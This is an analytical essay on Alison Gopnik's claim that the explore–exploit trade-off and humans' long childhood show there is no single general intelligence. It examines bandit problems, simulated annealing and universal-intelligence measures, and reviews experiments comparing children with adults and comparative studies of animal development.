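# Exploration, exploitation and childhood in Alison Gopnik's case against general intelligence

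## What Gopnik claims, and the search problem behind it

Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how young children learn. She argues that intelligence is not one quantity that a mind has more or less of, and that children and adults think differently because they have different jobs. Children mostly explore, which means they act and think in order to gain information, even if they get less immediate reward. Adults mostly exploit, which means they use what they already know to get the best reward available. Gopnik takes both terms from computer science, where the conflict between them is called the explore–exploit trade-off. It arises because the choice that gathers the most information is often not the one that earns the most reward. She thinks a long human childhood evolved to manage this trade-off.

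Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Gopnik thinks this goal makes no sense because there is no general intelligence to build. That claim goes well beyond a theory of childhood, since childhood could be a period specialised for exploration even if a single number could rank minds by intelligence.

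### The argument in steps

1. Exploring and exploiting conflict. Time and effort that go into finding things out do not go into using what is known.
2. The two activities need different capacities. Exploration benefits from flexibility, wide attention and a readiness to try unlikely ideas. Exploitation benefits from focus, self-control and long-term planning. Strength in one set tends to bring weakness in the other.
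3. Human beings divide the work by age. Children, whom adults feed and protect, specialise in exploring. Adults specialise in exploiting what they learned as children.
4. No single quantity is therefore "general intelligence". A four-year-old and a 35-year-old are good at different things, and neither simply has more of what the other has.
5. AGI, as a machine with a great deal of that quantity, is an incoherent target.

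In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) presents the case about childhood as a scientific hypothesis with evidence, but the conclusion about AGI comes from her talks and interviews. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), she said "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural" and called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". In Mindscape's *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking* (2025), she told the physicist Sean Carroll that she shows AI researchers a slide with the same statement and hears a sharp intake of breath. A lecture abstract from the Santa Fe Institute (2025) also opens with the statement, and adds old age as a further stage with its own kind of intelligence. None of the titles in Gopnik's own list of *Theoretical and Review Papers* mentions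 general intelligence or AGI.

She gave a slightly different reason to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025. Biologists once looked for the one thing that makes living things alive, and found many separate processes. She expects everyday ideas about general intelligence to be replaced in the same way. This argument from variety is weaker than the argument from conflict, because many separate processes could still vary together.

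People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the g factor is a statistical summary of this tendency. Psychologists disagree about how to explain it. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that IQ tests capture current cultural values and conditions.

Definitions of AGI vary just as much, and Gopnik's objection applies to some more than others. The simplest, a machine that equals or surpasses people in intelligence, does seem to treat intelligence as a quantity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet that standard one job at a time, whether or not the jobs all depend on a common quantity. Researchers also disagree about how to define intelligence itself. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025)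 contrasts François Chollet's definition, the ability to generalise and acquire new skills, with Pei Wang's, adaptation with limited resources.

### The bandit problem

The standard model of the explore–exploit trade-off is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and has to discover their payoffs by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Gopnik describes a learner with two levers, one that pays out half the time and one whose payoff is unknown.

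For example, suppose the known lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The new lever has a 0.3 probability of always giving 1 and a 0.7 probability of always giving 0. A single pull of the new lever reveals which kind it is, but earns only 0.3 on average, against 0.5 for the known lever. Finding out therefore means giving up an average reward of 0.2 on that pull.

Suppose a learner has N pulls. A learner who never tries the new lever earns 0.5N on average. One who tries it once and then keeps the better lever earns an average of 0.3 on the first pull. Each later pull pays 1 with probability 0.3 and an average of 0.5 with probability 0.7, which averages out to 0.65. The expected total is 0.3 + 0.65(N − 1).

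| Pulls (N) | Never try the new lever | Try it once, keep the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |

The levers are the same in every row, and only the horizon changes, which is the number of remaining choices in which new information can still be useful. The longer horizon at the start is one of two reasons Gopnik gives for exploring early and exploiting later. The other is that a beginner knows less and so has more to gain from exploring.

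### Local optima and simulated annealing

A player in a bandit problem gathers new data from the world. Gopnik applies the same idea to a mental search through possible explanations or plans, where the main drawback of exploring is the time spent on bad ideas.

The possible solutions to a problem can be represented as points in a landscape, where height is the quality of the solution. The obvious search method, hill-climbing, makes a small change, keeps it if the solution improves, and repeats. It is quick, but it can stop at a local optimum, a point that is better than everything close by but worse than something further away. In *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Gopnik gives the example of early computer designers who kept refining the keyboard, which no small change would turn into a mouse.

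Simulated annealing is a search method that deals with this by starting with a lot of randomness and gradually reducing it. The name comes from metallurgy, where heating a metal and then cooling it makes it more robust. The search always accepts a step that improves the result, and accepts a step that is worse by an amount d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is the "temperature". A high temperature makes large, random moves likely, and the program lowers it as the search proceeds.

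In a row of five solutions with heights 5, 4, 2, 6 and 9, a hill-climbing search that starts at the 5 stays there, because the only neighbour is lower. To reach the 9, a search must accept a drop of 1 and then a drop of 2. At T = 2, the chance of accepting both, if the program proposes them, is e^(−0.5) × e^(−1), or about 22%. At T = 0.2, it is e^(−15), or about 3 in 10 million.

A search that stays hot leaves the best solution about as easily as it left the poor one. From the 9, the step back down to the 6 is a drop of 3, and at T = 2 the chance of accepting it is again 22%. At T = 0.2, the search stays at the 9. The schedule therefore starts hot enough for the search to cross the valleys, then cools enough for it to settle.

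Gopnik describes childhood as evolution's way of performing simulated annealing. Four-year-olds are noisy, distractible and full of strange ideas, which makes them poor at getting things done. She argues that these same traits amount to a high-temperature search, which cools as children grow up. Testing whether children search this way requires experiments with children and adults.

The slogan overstates the comparison. In the Mindscape interview Gopnik calls hot-then-cold "the best strategy", but in the column she says there is no simple way to resolve the trade-off, and that some of the most effective methods alternate repeatedly between exploring and exploiting. One long warm period at the start of life is a reasonable schedule, but the mathematics doesn't show that it is the best one.

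### From a trade-off to "no single scale"

The lever example gives some support to the argument that a trade-off rules out a single scale. Suppose a cautious agent never touches an unfamiliar lever, while a curious agent always tries it once. The cautious agent earns more over two pulls and the curious agent earns more over ten, so we can't say which is the better decision-maker without specifying the number of pulls.

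But this result depends entirely on the agents' fixed habits. A third agent could count the remaining pulls, ignoring the new lever when there are only one or two and trying it when there are three or more. It earns 1.0 over two pulls and 6.15 over ten, and at every N it does at least as well as both the others. This agent still faces the trade-off, because it gives up 0.2 whenever it tries the new lever. But the trade-off is between two actions at one moment, so it does not force an agent to be good at one kind of action and bad at the other.

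Gopnik's own examples include systems that both explore and exploit. Simulated annealing is a single program with a hot stage for exploring and a cold one for exploiting. Gopnik notes in her 2020 paper that one learner can explore first and exploit later within a single task, and that honeybee colonies have scouts and workers at the same time. In a colony of fixed size, each extra scout means one fewer worker, but a colony of 10,000 bees can have more scouts and more workers than a colony of 1,000. So one system can be better than another at both exploring and exploiting, even if each must trade one off against the other within its fixed resources.

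So the argument depends heavily on its second step, that the capacities themselves interfere with each other within one mind. This is plausible for human brains. Young brains form many new connections and change easily. As they age, they strengthen the connections they use and prune the rest, which makes them more effective but less flexible, and they cannot easily switch back.

The step needs separate support for machines. Scientific American reports Gopnik's view that similar principles and limitations apply to them, and the Santa Fe Institute abstract links different types of AI to different capacities, pairing curiosity-driven learning with exploration and large language models with passing on culture. But a program can store two sets of settings and easily switch between them, or run a hot search and a cold one side by side. Gopnik told Mindscape that she works with AI researchers at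 Berkeley to build active learning and causal reasoning into AI systems. If that work succeeds, a machine will gain a capacity it lacked, and the lever problem doesn't imply that it must lose another.

### How far the trade-off can be solved

A defender of Gopnik could reply that the pull-counting agent's problem is too easy to be a fair test. The agent is told the odds, the number of pulls and that one try is conclusive. This leaves open how much of its success would carry over to harder problems.

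Mathematicians have solved more of the bandit problem than they once expected to. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, retell an anecdote about a researcher who, on hearing that someone had solved the problem, replied that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved. John Gittins had solved an important version of it, in which the game has no fixed end and a reward's value is multiplied by a constant discount factor β for each pull it is delayed. With β = 0.9, a reward one pull from now is worth 90% of the same reward now. The best strategy is the same as if the game had a 10% chance of ending after every pull.

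The solution gives each lever a number, now called its Gittins index, and the best strategy is always to pull the lever with the highest index. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the index as an average discounted reward per pull, with the option to stop once the lever no longer looks good. The index is also the amount a perfectly reliable lever would have to pay for a player to have no preference between the two levers.

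The new lever's index can be found by comparing it with a reliable lever that pays λ every time, which is worth λ/(1 − β) over the whole game. Trying the new lever is worth 0.3/(1 − β), from the case where it pays for ever, plus 0.7βλ/(1 − β), from the case where it fails and the player goes back to the reliable lever. The index is the λ that makes the two options equal, which is 0.3/(1 − 0.7β). At β = 0.5, where the game lasts two pulls on average, the index is 0.46. This is below the known lever's index of 0.5, so the player should leave the new one alone. At β = 0.9, where the game lasts ten pulls on average, the index is 0.81 and the player should try it.

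The index accounts for more than the next move. Scully and Terenin describe a player who already holds a prize of 10 and can open either or both of two boxes for 1 each, keeping only the best prize at the end. The first box contains 14 half the time and otherwise nothing. The second contains 18 one time in five and otherwise nothing. A player who looks one step ahead opens the first box, for an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But starting with the second box, and opening the first only if the second is empty, nets 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for the reverse order. The second box also has the higher index, 13 against 12, so following the index gives the better order. In other versions of the puzzle, there is no limit to how far the one-step player can fall behind.

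Exploration and exploitation conflict here, but giving each option a single number is enough to balance them perfectly. These numbers rank levers and boxes, not minds, and they change with the discount factor.

*Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) explains that the method also applies only to independent bandits, so that a player can work out the index of each one separately. Ten levers with 100 possible states of knowledge each then require calculations over 1,000 states. If pulling one lever also gives the player information about the others, the player has to consider combinations of states, and there are 100^10 of those, or 10^20. Most real situations are more like the second case. For example, a child who learns that one switch works a lamp has learned something about switches in general. Scully and Terenin report that the computer scientist Tor Lattimore calls Gittins's setting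 the "miraculous case", in contrast to general problems where nobody can compute the best policy.

Gopnik is therefore right that realistic versions of the trade-off are intractable, and that people and machines must rely on rules of thumb. One such rule is to try things at random, and another is to choose the actions likely to give the most information. Any rule will suit some problems better than others, which counts against a perfect all-rounder but does not rule out a better one, since one set of rules can still beat another on every problem that anyone cares about. Scully and Terenin show that policies built on the Gittins index often do very well even on problems where they are no longer optimal.

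### Generality over a set of tasks

If what an agent can do depends on the task, one answer is to build the tasks into the definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 with a measure they called universal intelligence. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. V(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward in environment ν, and the sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments count for more. An agent that explores too little earns less reward in environments where exploration helps, and one that explores too much earns less in others. The sum combines the effects of this trade-off into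 a single number.

A decathlon works in a similar way. Sprinting and shot-putting favour different bodies, and there is still a winner, but who wins depends on the points table. The ranking of minds likewise depends on how the tasks are weighted. In a test made up of two-pull and ten-pull lever games, for example, the curious agent has the higher average unless about 96% or more of the games are two-pull games, when the cautious agent overtakes it.

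In universal intelligence, the weight given to each environment depends on the choice of a reference computer, the machine whose programming language fixes how long each description is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, tested the effect of that choice on AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when its assumptions about which environments are likely match the weights in the sum. They built a different set of weights, which puts most of the probability on a world that permanently stops rewarding any agent that departs from one chosen policy. An agent that starts from those assumptions never departs from the policy, so it never finds out whether the rewards would really stop. By changing the reference computer, Leike and Hutter could push AIXI's score as close as they liked to the minimum, and the score of any computable policy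 as close as they liked to the maximum. They called the measure, which Hutter had helped invent, "entirely subjective".

These weightings are contrived, but the ordinary ones have problems too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need a description longer than 100 bits, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. A high scorer can also do badly in the one environment that matters to its users. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues, for example, that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of Earth, when a system built for driving is available.

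One agent can beat another without weighting the environments if it does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. The pull-counting agent does this in the lever games, but no agent can do it over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is "Pareto optimal" there, which means that no rival can improve on it in one environment without doing worse in another. This is the strongest formal support for Gopnik's position, but it may prove too much. The result also covers a policy that repeats one action for ever, whatever happens, and few people would conclude that such a policy is as intelligent as a four-year-old.

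Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, define generality more narrowly, considering only tasks that people do, would do or would benefit from. They call one model more general than another, relative to a set of such tasks, if it reaches a required standard on more of them and at least matches the other model on every task where that model reaches the standard. They deliberately leave aside whether generality over all possible tasks makes sense. They agree with Gopnik that exploration is important, and criticise AI developers for seeking generality from fixed collections of data. But they treat exploration as the route to general intelligence, while she treats its conflict with exploitation as a reason to drop the idea of general intelligence.

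Their definition doesn't assign points to tasks, so it often gives no ranking. If a child passes some tasks that an adult fails, and the adult passes some that the child fails, neither is more general. Gopnik could accept this. She would have a harder time with a machine that passed every task on the list, because it would be general in this sense without any single scale of intelligence. Someone still has to write the list, though, and a list of office tasks would leave out most of what a four-year-old does well.

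## Experiments comparing children with adults

If exploring and exploiting need conflicting capacities, and children specialise in exploring, then children should do better than adults on some tasks and worse on others. Exploration should also be the reason for the difference. A child who answers at random will sometimes find something that adults miss, but this would only show that children are erratic.

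Good evidence is hard to collect because experimenters almost always set a goal, which favours people who are good at pursuing goals. Gopnik acknowledges that adults nearly always do better in the laboratory, and her case rests on a few exceptions.

### The blicket detector

The best-known exception uses a blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called "blickets", on it. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared how readily preschoolers and adults learn two rules about such a machine. Under the "individual" rule, one blicket turns the machine on, while the "combination" rule requires two.

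Each participant first watched a demonstration that fitted one of the rules. Everyone then watched the same ambiguous demonstration with three new blocks, D, E and F. Neither D nor E turned the machine on by itself, but D and F together did. Participants who had learned the individual rule should conclude that only F is a blicket, while those who had learned the combination rule should conclude that both D and F are.

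The first experiment involved 32 four-year-olds and 143 undergraduates. The second involved 74 children, mostly aged 4 and 5, and 82 undergraduates. The percentages show how often each group called a block a blicket.

| Rule demonstrated | Judgement | Experiment | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | D is a blicket (right) | First | 66% | 24% |
| Combination | D is a blicket (right) | Second | 92% | 25% |
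| Individual | F is a blicket (right) | First | 75% | 98% |
| Individual | F is a blicket (right) | Second | 80% | 82% |
| Individual | D is a blicket (wrong) | First | 19% | 7% |
| Individual | D is a blicket (wrong) | Second | 32% | 11% |

In the second experiment the researchers also asked which blocks would turn the machine on, in case adults were just interpreting the word "blicket" too strictly. After the combination demonstration, 21 of 25 children chose more than one block, while 18 of 28 adults chose only one. After the individual demonstration, no child chose more than one. Children who guessed or said yes to everything would not have answered differently after the two demonstrations.

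Lucas and colleagues then tested 27 more adults with a different story, in which flowers made a toy bear sneeze. None of these adults picked out the flower that worked only in combination. Gopnik reports that her group found the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru, and among children in Head Start, a US preschool programme for low-income families. In the talk abstract *When children are better learners than adults are* (2017), Gopnik writes that the Head Start children were in Oakland, California.

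A trade-off requires adults to have an advantage too, most obviously in inferring the individual rule. Gopnik wrote in her 2020 paper that children and adults were equally good at this, but she said on the Mindscape podcast in 2025 that adults do better. Lucas and colleagues found no significant difference. The adults' answers were closer to the ideal in all four comparisons, but with only 16 and 25 children in the relevant groups, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference. They establish that children did better with the unlikely rule, but not that this advantage came with a disadvantage on the individual rule.

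### Weaker beliefs or a different kind of search

Children may do well with the combination rule simply because they have seen fewer machines. In Bayesian terms, a learner starts with a prior, which is how likely each hypothesis seems before the new evidence, and then adjusts it. Suppose an adult gives the combination rule a 1% chance and a child gives it 20%, and the demonstration is ten times as likely under the combination rule as under the individual one. The adult's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. The child's go from 20:80 to 200:80, or about 71%, even though both reasoned in the same way. If this is the whole explanation, children are just less experienced than adults, and we don't need to suppose that they have a different kind of mind.

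Lucas and colleagues fitted a model of this sort to their results. The model included the learner's initial belief about how many blickets the machine needs. The best-fitting variance for this belief was 0.05 for adults, who were almost certain that one was enough, and 1.9 for children, who were less certain.

The researchers also considered whether children search more widely, as in simulated annealing. A "hot" search would make children less attached to their existing beliefs, but would also make each new observation count for less. The two accounts made almost identical predictions in these experiments, and the researchers said they could not distinguish between them. Gopnik, Thomas Griffiths and Christopher Lucas left both possibilities open in *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015).

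Children become less flexible when they have more information. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* describes experiments with puzzle boxes that open in several ways. Children aged 7 to 11 who had watched a demonstration came up with fewer new solutions, as the weaker-priors account would predict.

The pattern across ages is harder to explain by the growth of knowledge alone, which should make flexibility fall steadily. In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) tested people from preschool to adulthood on a physical problem and a social one. The physical problem was to work out whether single objects or combinations of objects made a machine work. Preschoolers did best, followed by school-aged children, then adolescents and adults.

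The social problem was about why people take risks. In one version, Mary and Josie both play on a trampoline and avoid a diving board, which suggests the trampoline is safe, not that Mary is brave. Preschoolers tended to give the explanation that fitted the evidence, while 6-year-olds and adults tended to explain actions by personality even when the evidence pointed to the situation. Adolescents were about as flexible as the preschoolers.

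Adolescents know more about people than 6-year-olds do, so the amount of experience alone cannot explain why their flexibility recovers. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that adolescence may be an extra round of annealing for social matters. But experience can also weaken a belief. For example, a teenager who has watched friends behave differently in different company has new evidence that situations affect behavior. Because learning about machines and learning about people gave opposite results, one "temperature" is unlikely to describe a whole mind at a given age.

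Stronger evidence that capacities conflict comes from changing the brain without changing what a person knows. Gopnik and colleagues cite an experiment that used a weak electric current to interfere with prefrontal areas, which are involved in self-control. People then gave a wider range of answers on a test of divergent thinking, which rewards variety. Gopnik also cites evidence that young children remember things outside the focus of their attention better than older children and adults do. Adults' ability to concentrate on what matters to the task could directly cause their poorer memory for other things.

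### The learning trap

In the blicket experiments, the researchers chose what evidence participants saw. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) instead let participants decide which evidence to collect, and penalized them for bad choices.

The player sees 16 blocks one at a time and decides whether to put each one on a machine. There are four of each type: white striped, black striped, white spotted and black spotted. Each block of one type loses the player two stickers, and each block of the other three types earns one. If the white striped blocks lose stickers, a player who tries one may conclude that all striped blocks are bad. That player will avoid the black striped blocks and never discover that they earn stickers. This is a learning trap, a false belief that persists because it stops the learner from gathering the evidence against it.

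Of 42 adults who played online, 10% learned the correct two-part rule, and 69% settled on a rule about colour alone or pattern alone. Liquin and Gopnik then compared 64 children aged 4 to 7 with 45 adults. The odds of learning the two-part rule instead of a simpler one were about ten times as high for 4- and 5-year-olds as for adults, and more than three times as high for 6- and 7-year-olds. The number of blocks people tried accounted for the difference. At any age, those who tried more blocks were more likely to learn the rule.

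The youngest children learned the most but had the lowest scores. Players started with four stickers (for adults, stars worth two cents each). The 4- and 5-year-olds finished with an average of 8.75, the 6- and 7-year-olds with 10.53, and the adults with 11.16. This is much closer to a real trade-off than the blicket result, because the same behaviour helped with learning and hurt the score. But a player who puts every block on the machine without thinking finishes with 4 + 12 − 8 = 8, only slightly below the youngest children's average.

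Adults who avoided the doubtful blocks were not necessarily making a mistake. With four of a doubtful type still to come, trying the first one gains four if the type is good and loses two if it is bad, so it is worth trying if the chance that it is good is more than one in three. When only one is left, the chance has to be more than two in three. Whether an adult should have explored therefore depended on how confident they were and how much of the game remained.

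Weaker priors do not seem to explain the results of this experiment. Liquin and Gopnik asked participants to guess whether each of the first four blocks would earn them stickers, and found no significant difference between the guesses of children and adults. But children were more willing to try a block they expected to lose them stickers. The 4- and 5-year-olds did so about 76% of the time, compared with 29% for 6- and 7-year-olds and 6% for adults.

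In a further study of 64 children aged 4 and 5 and 70 adults, the experimenter chose which blocks to test. Among people who saw all four types tested, 59% of the children and 43% of the adults learned the two-part rule. Among those who saw only three types tested, as a cautious adult would, 16% of the children and 6% of the adults learned it. The difference between the age groups was not significant.

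The two best-known results have different explanations. In the blicket experiments, children and adults saw the same evidence but drew different conclusions, possibly because children have weaker priors. In the learning trap experiments, children and adults drew similar conclusions when they had the same evidence, but children collected more evidence, possibly because they were more willing to risk a loss.

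The comparison has some weaknesses. Children played in person, and the experimenter sorted the blocks they had tried into piles marked with a happy or a sad face. The adults had no such memory aid. Children also had no significant advantage when asked about blocks of a new colour, so they may have learned about the blocks in front of them rather than a general rule.

### Whether children are seeking information

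Children may give up stickers for reasons other than curiosity. At the end of the last study, the experimenter told participants the rule, demonstrated it, and gave them four more blocks that they could put on the machine. Participants had almost nothing left to find out, yet children still used 57% of the blocks that lost stickers, compared with 7% for adults. The children may have enjoyed working the machine, or found it hard to hold back. Impulsiveness is hard to distinguish from exploration in this game because participants explore by acting and often exploit by doing nothing.

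Preschoolers are more selective in other games. In *What's in the Box?*, Lapidow and Bonawitz (2023) offered 4- and 5-year-olds a choice between an open box, which they could see was worth two marbles, and a closed one. Children who knew nothing about what the closed boxes might hold chose them only 36% of the time. A second group, who had seen the possible contents, chose them 58% of the time, and did so more often when the closed boxes were worth more on average.

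A third experiment, with 54 children, varied whether the information would be useful. The children chose a closed box 77% of the time when opening it told them about later boxes from the same set. This fell to 54% when the boxes changed after every choice, and to 42% when the experimenter opened the chosen boxes only at the end. The closed boxes gave about the same reward as the open ones, so the children were not choosing them just to get a bigger prize. The study shows that children can explore to get useful information, but it included no adults, so it does not show that children value information more than adults do.

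In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) analysed the choices of 87 children in a hide-and-seek game that offered no prizes. The children could switch freely between three characters with different hiding patterns. When they switched, they tended to pick characters they had played with less, and those whose hiding places they could expect to get better at guessing. The same researchers had earlier found that novelty and learning progress guide adults too.

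Adults are better than younger children at deciding when exploration is worthwhile. Lapidow and Bonawitz describe an experiment in which adults and 11- and 12-year-olds adjusted how much they explored to the number of choices they had left, as the pull-counting agent does in the lever game. The 5- and 6-year-olds showed no sign of doing so. Lapidow and Bonawitz also cite evidence that children aged 7 to 10 are more likely than adults to keep looking for information once they have the answer.

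### Whether younger children explore more

Researchers disagree even about the basic trend. According to *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures*, the evidence on when people choose to switch strategies conflicts, probably because the tasks, populations and measures vary so much.

In games with rewards, younger children usually explore more. Meder and colleagues asked children to uncover tiles on a grid and found that random exploration fell between the ages of 4 and 9, as Colantonio, Bass and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play*. Lapidow and Bonawitz add that even the 4-year-olds in that research deliberately sought out uncertain options.

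More exploration does not always lead to better discoveries. In *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) analysed 281 people aged 5 to 55 who played a similar game. Each had 25 choices on a grid of 64 tiles, where neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards and players could return to a good tile. The youngest children tried the most tiles, but both the average reward and the best reward people found rose with age. Giron and colleagues concluded that exploration and exploitation both improve as people grow up. This is a serious problem for the claim that one must get worse as the other gets better.

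The same study gives some support to the comparison with simulated annealing, though in a different form from Gopnik's. Giron and colleagues described each player with three settings: how far the player generalised from one tile to others nearby, how attractive the player found uncertain tiles, and how random the choices were. All three changed quickly during childhood and levelled off in adulthood, whereas only the third would change if growing up just made people less random. This looks like an annealing search through possible strategies. None of the search programs the researchers tested found strategies reliably better than the adults'. Because the study compared people of different ages instead of following them as they grew up, it shows the average path and not how any one child's strategy changes.

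In free play, exploration can increase with age. Colantonio and colleagues describe a study by Pelz and Kidd in which children aged 2 to 12 played a tablet game about feeding monsters. Older children's play was more complex and less repetitive. Colantonio and colleagues then combined 662 play sessions by 432 children aged 3 to 11, and recorded whether each child stayed with the same thing, switched to another or stopped. Older children switched more (a correlation with age of 0.16) and stayed less (−0.18). These overall correlations are weak, and they came from the sessions with unfamiliar toys on a screen, where the correlations were 0.29 and −0.25. There was no clear trend when children opened themed envelopes or chose science facts. Older children also remembered more about how the toys worked.

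Part of the disagreement is about what counts as exploration. A child who presses the same button again and again counts as repetitive in the toy study, but a child who keeps putting blocks on a machine despite the penalty counts as exploratory in the learning trap. A child can also switch often between buttons without trying many of them, by going back and forth between two. Repetition may be sensible for a young child who has trouble remembering what a button did.

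Gopnik notes that young children are better than older ones at imagining new uses for an existing object, but worse than adults at making a useful new tool. Making a new tool requires both exploration and abilities she assigns to exploitation, because the toolmaker has to think of alternatives, choose one that is likely to work and carry it out. Gopnik says adult science and technology also combine the two.

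## Long childhoods in humans and other species

Explaining why human childhood lasts so long requires evidence about evolution. Humans have an unusual life history, the biological term for how a species divides its lifespan among growth, reproduction and old age. In the 2020 paper, Gopnik notes that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of 7, while children in foraging societies cannot support themselves until they are at least 15. At rest, the brain uses more than 60% of a 4-year-old's calories, compared with about 20% of an adult's. Human mothers also have babies closer together than other apes do, so they often have several dependent children at once.

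Long childhoods take so many resources that they are unlikely to persist in a species unless they bring some benefit. Gopnik argues that the exploring children do in these years brings benefits in adulthood that make up for the resources used.

### Why a protected period might work best

Gopnik gives several reasons why dividing exploration and exploitation by age could be better than dividing them between individuals, as honeybees do with scouts and workers. When some individuals explore for others, free riders can benefit without exploring. A child and the adult she becomes are the same individual, so their interests match, and the people who feed her are usually relatives who share some of her genes. Growing up also automatically puts exploration before exploitation. A protected child doesn't have to find her own food, so she can have a mind that would handicap an animal that had to fend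 for itself.

Early competence works better in a predictable world. Chickens hatch with elaborate but narrow abilities, use them well from the start and mature quickly. Exploration is more useful where conditions vary and there are many possible ways to live. But if conditions vary too much, a child gains little from exploring, because what she learns will no longer be true when she grows up. Gopnik therefore expects long childhoods where the environment mixes the predictable with the unpredictable. She suggests that human ancestors faced such conditions because the climate changed, they migrated, and they kept changing the culture their children would grow up in.

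### Evidence from other animals

If this is right, animals that depend on learning should grow up slowly. Crows and other corvids have large brains and long periods of dependence, as do primates. Cabbage white butterflies that rely more on learning take longer to develop and have fewer young. Gopnik (2019), in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, extended the pattern to marsupials, whales, plants and immune systems. This broader claim can depend less on curiosity or play, since plants have neither.

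Gopnik said on the Mindscape podcast that octopuses are smart without having a long childhood, and that different animals solve the explore–exploit problem in different ways. A long childhood is therefore not necessary for flexible behaviour, though it may still be a common way of getting it.

Young animals tend to explore more than adults. Sarah Benson-Amram and Kay Holekamp gave wild spotted hyenas a puzzle box with food inside. The juveniles were less afraid of it and more persistent, and at first they tried a greater variety of actions, but they opened it no more often than the adults did. In another experiment, young rats chose to approach a signal that came before an electric shock rather than an uninformative signal, while adults did the opposite. The young rats were especially likely to approach the shock signal when their mother was present, which fits Gopnik's view that exploration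 depends on protection.

The best evidence for a trade-off comes from tasks where the young outperform adults. Young mice learn that a rule has been reversed faster than mature mice do, and Gopnik cites a similar result in great tits. Such results are uncommon in corvids. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 papers, of which 33 reported how performance or behaviour changed with age. It improved in 20, declined in 4, stayed stable in 5 and showed no pattern in 4. The typical study had only 12 birds, and many measured skills that nobody would expect to decline with age, such as following another bird's gaze.

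Ravens also complicate the idea that exploration starts high and then falls. They approached new objects more often at about 5 months than as fledglings, then less often by 16 months. Their abilities also develop quickly. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, their scores on a broad set of tests did not change between 4 and 16 months.

### What comparisons across species can show

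Related species are not independent evidence. If one ancestral bird had a large brain and slow-growing young, a hundred descendant species might inherit both traits, and a simple correlation would count one evolutionary event a hundred times. Phylogenetic methods correct for this by using the family tree to test, in effect, whether the two traits tend to change together along its branches.

The association remains after the correction. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* compared 1,886 species and found that species whose chicks are most independent at hatching have smaller brains for their body size than species whose chicks hatch helpless. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 1,176 bird species, which found that brain size evolved together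 with the length of time parents feed their young. In primates, *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) combined 44 published analyses and found a consistent link between life history and brain size relative to body size.

But a large brain is not necessarily an exploratory one. *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* comes closer to measuring thought, and finds that helplessness at birth evolved together with better performance. However, the task came from research on self-control, which Gopnik counts as a strength of adult exploitation. Long dependence may help build abilities for both exploration and exploitation.

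These methods also do not establish whether slow development made large brains possible, large brains slowed development, or each promoted the other. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that most standard methods assume that causes run in one direction, while brain evolution probably involves feedback.

### Rival explanations of childhood

Van Schaik and colleagues favour an explanation based on energy. A growing brain needs a constant supply of calories long before it can help a young animal find food, so the animal could not fuel a large brain by itself and relies on its parents for the energy. On this account, a long childhood is mainly a consequence of the large brain's energy needs, and exploration is something children can do while they grow up.

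Gopnik's figure for the 4-year-old brain supports this energy explanation at least as well as her own. It comes from research by Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues, who found that children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the most energy. The energy explanation explains later childhood less well, because the brain is close to its adult size many years before a forager can support herself. Alternatively, childhood may be long simply because human life is long, with every stage lengthened in proportion.

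Hillard Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that children need the time to learn to hunt and gather. Some animals also learn such skills slowly. Miller and colleagues report that wild chimpanzees mastered their most complex tool task, part of fishing for termites, at over 11 years old on average, about the age of sexual maturity. In many tool-using species, the young are strong enough to use tools long before they can use them efficiently.

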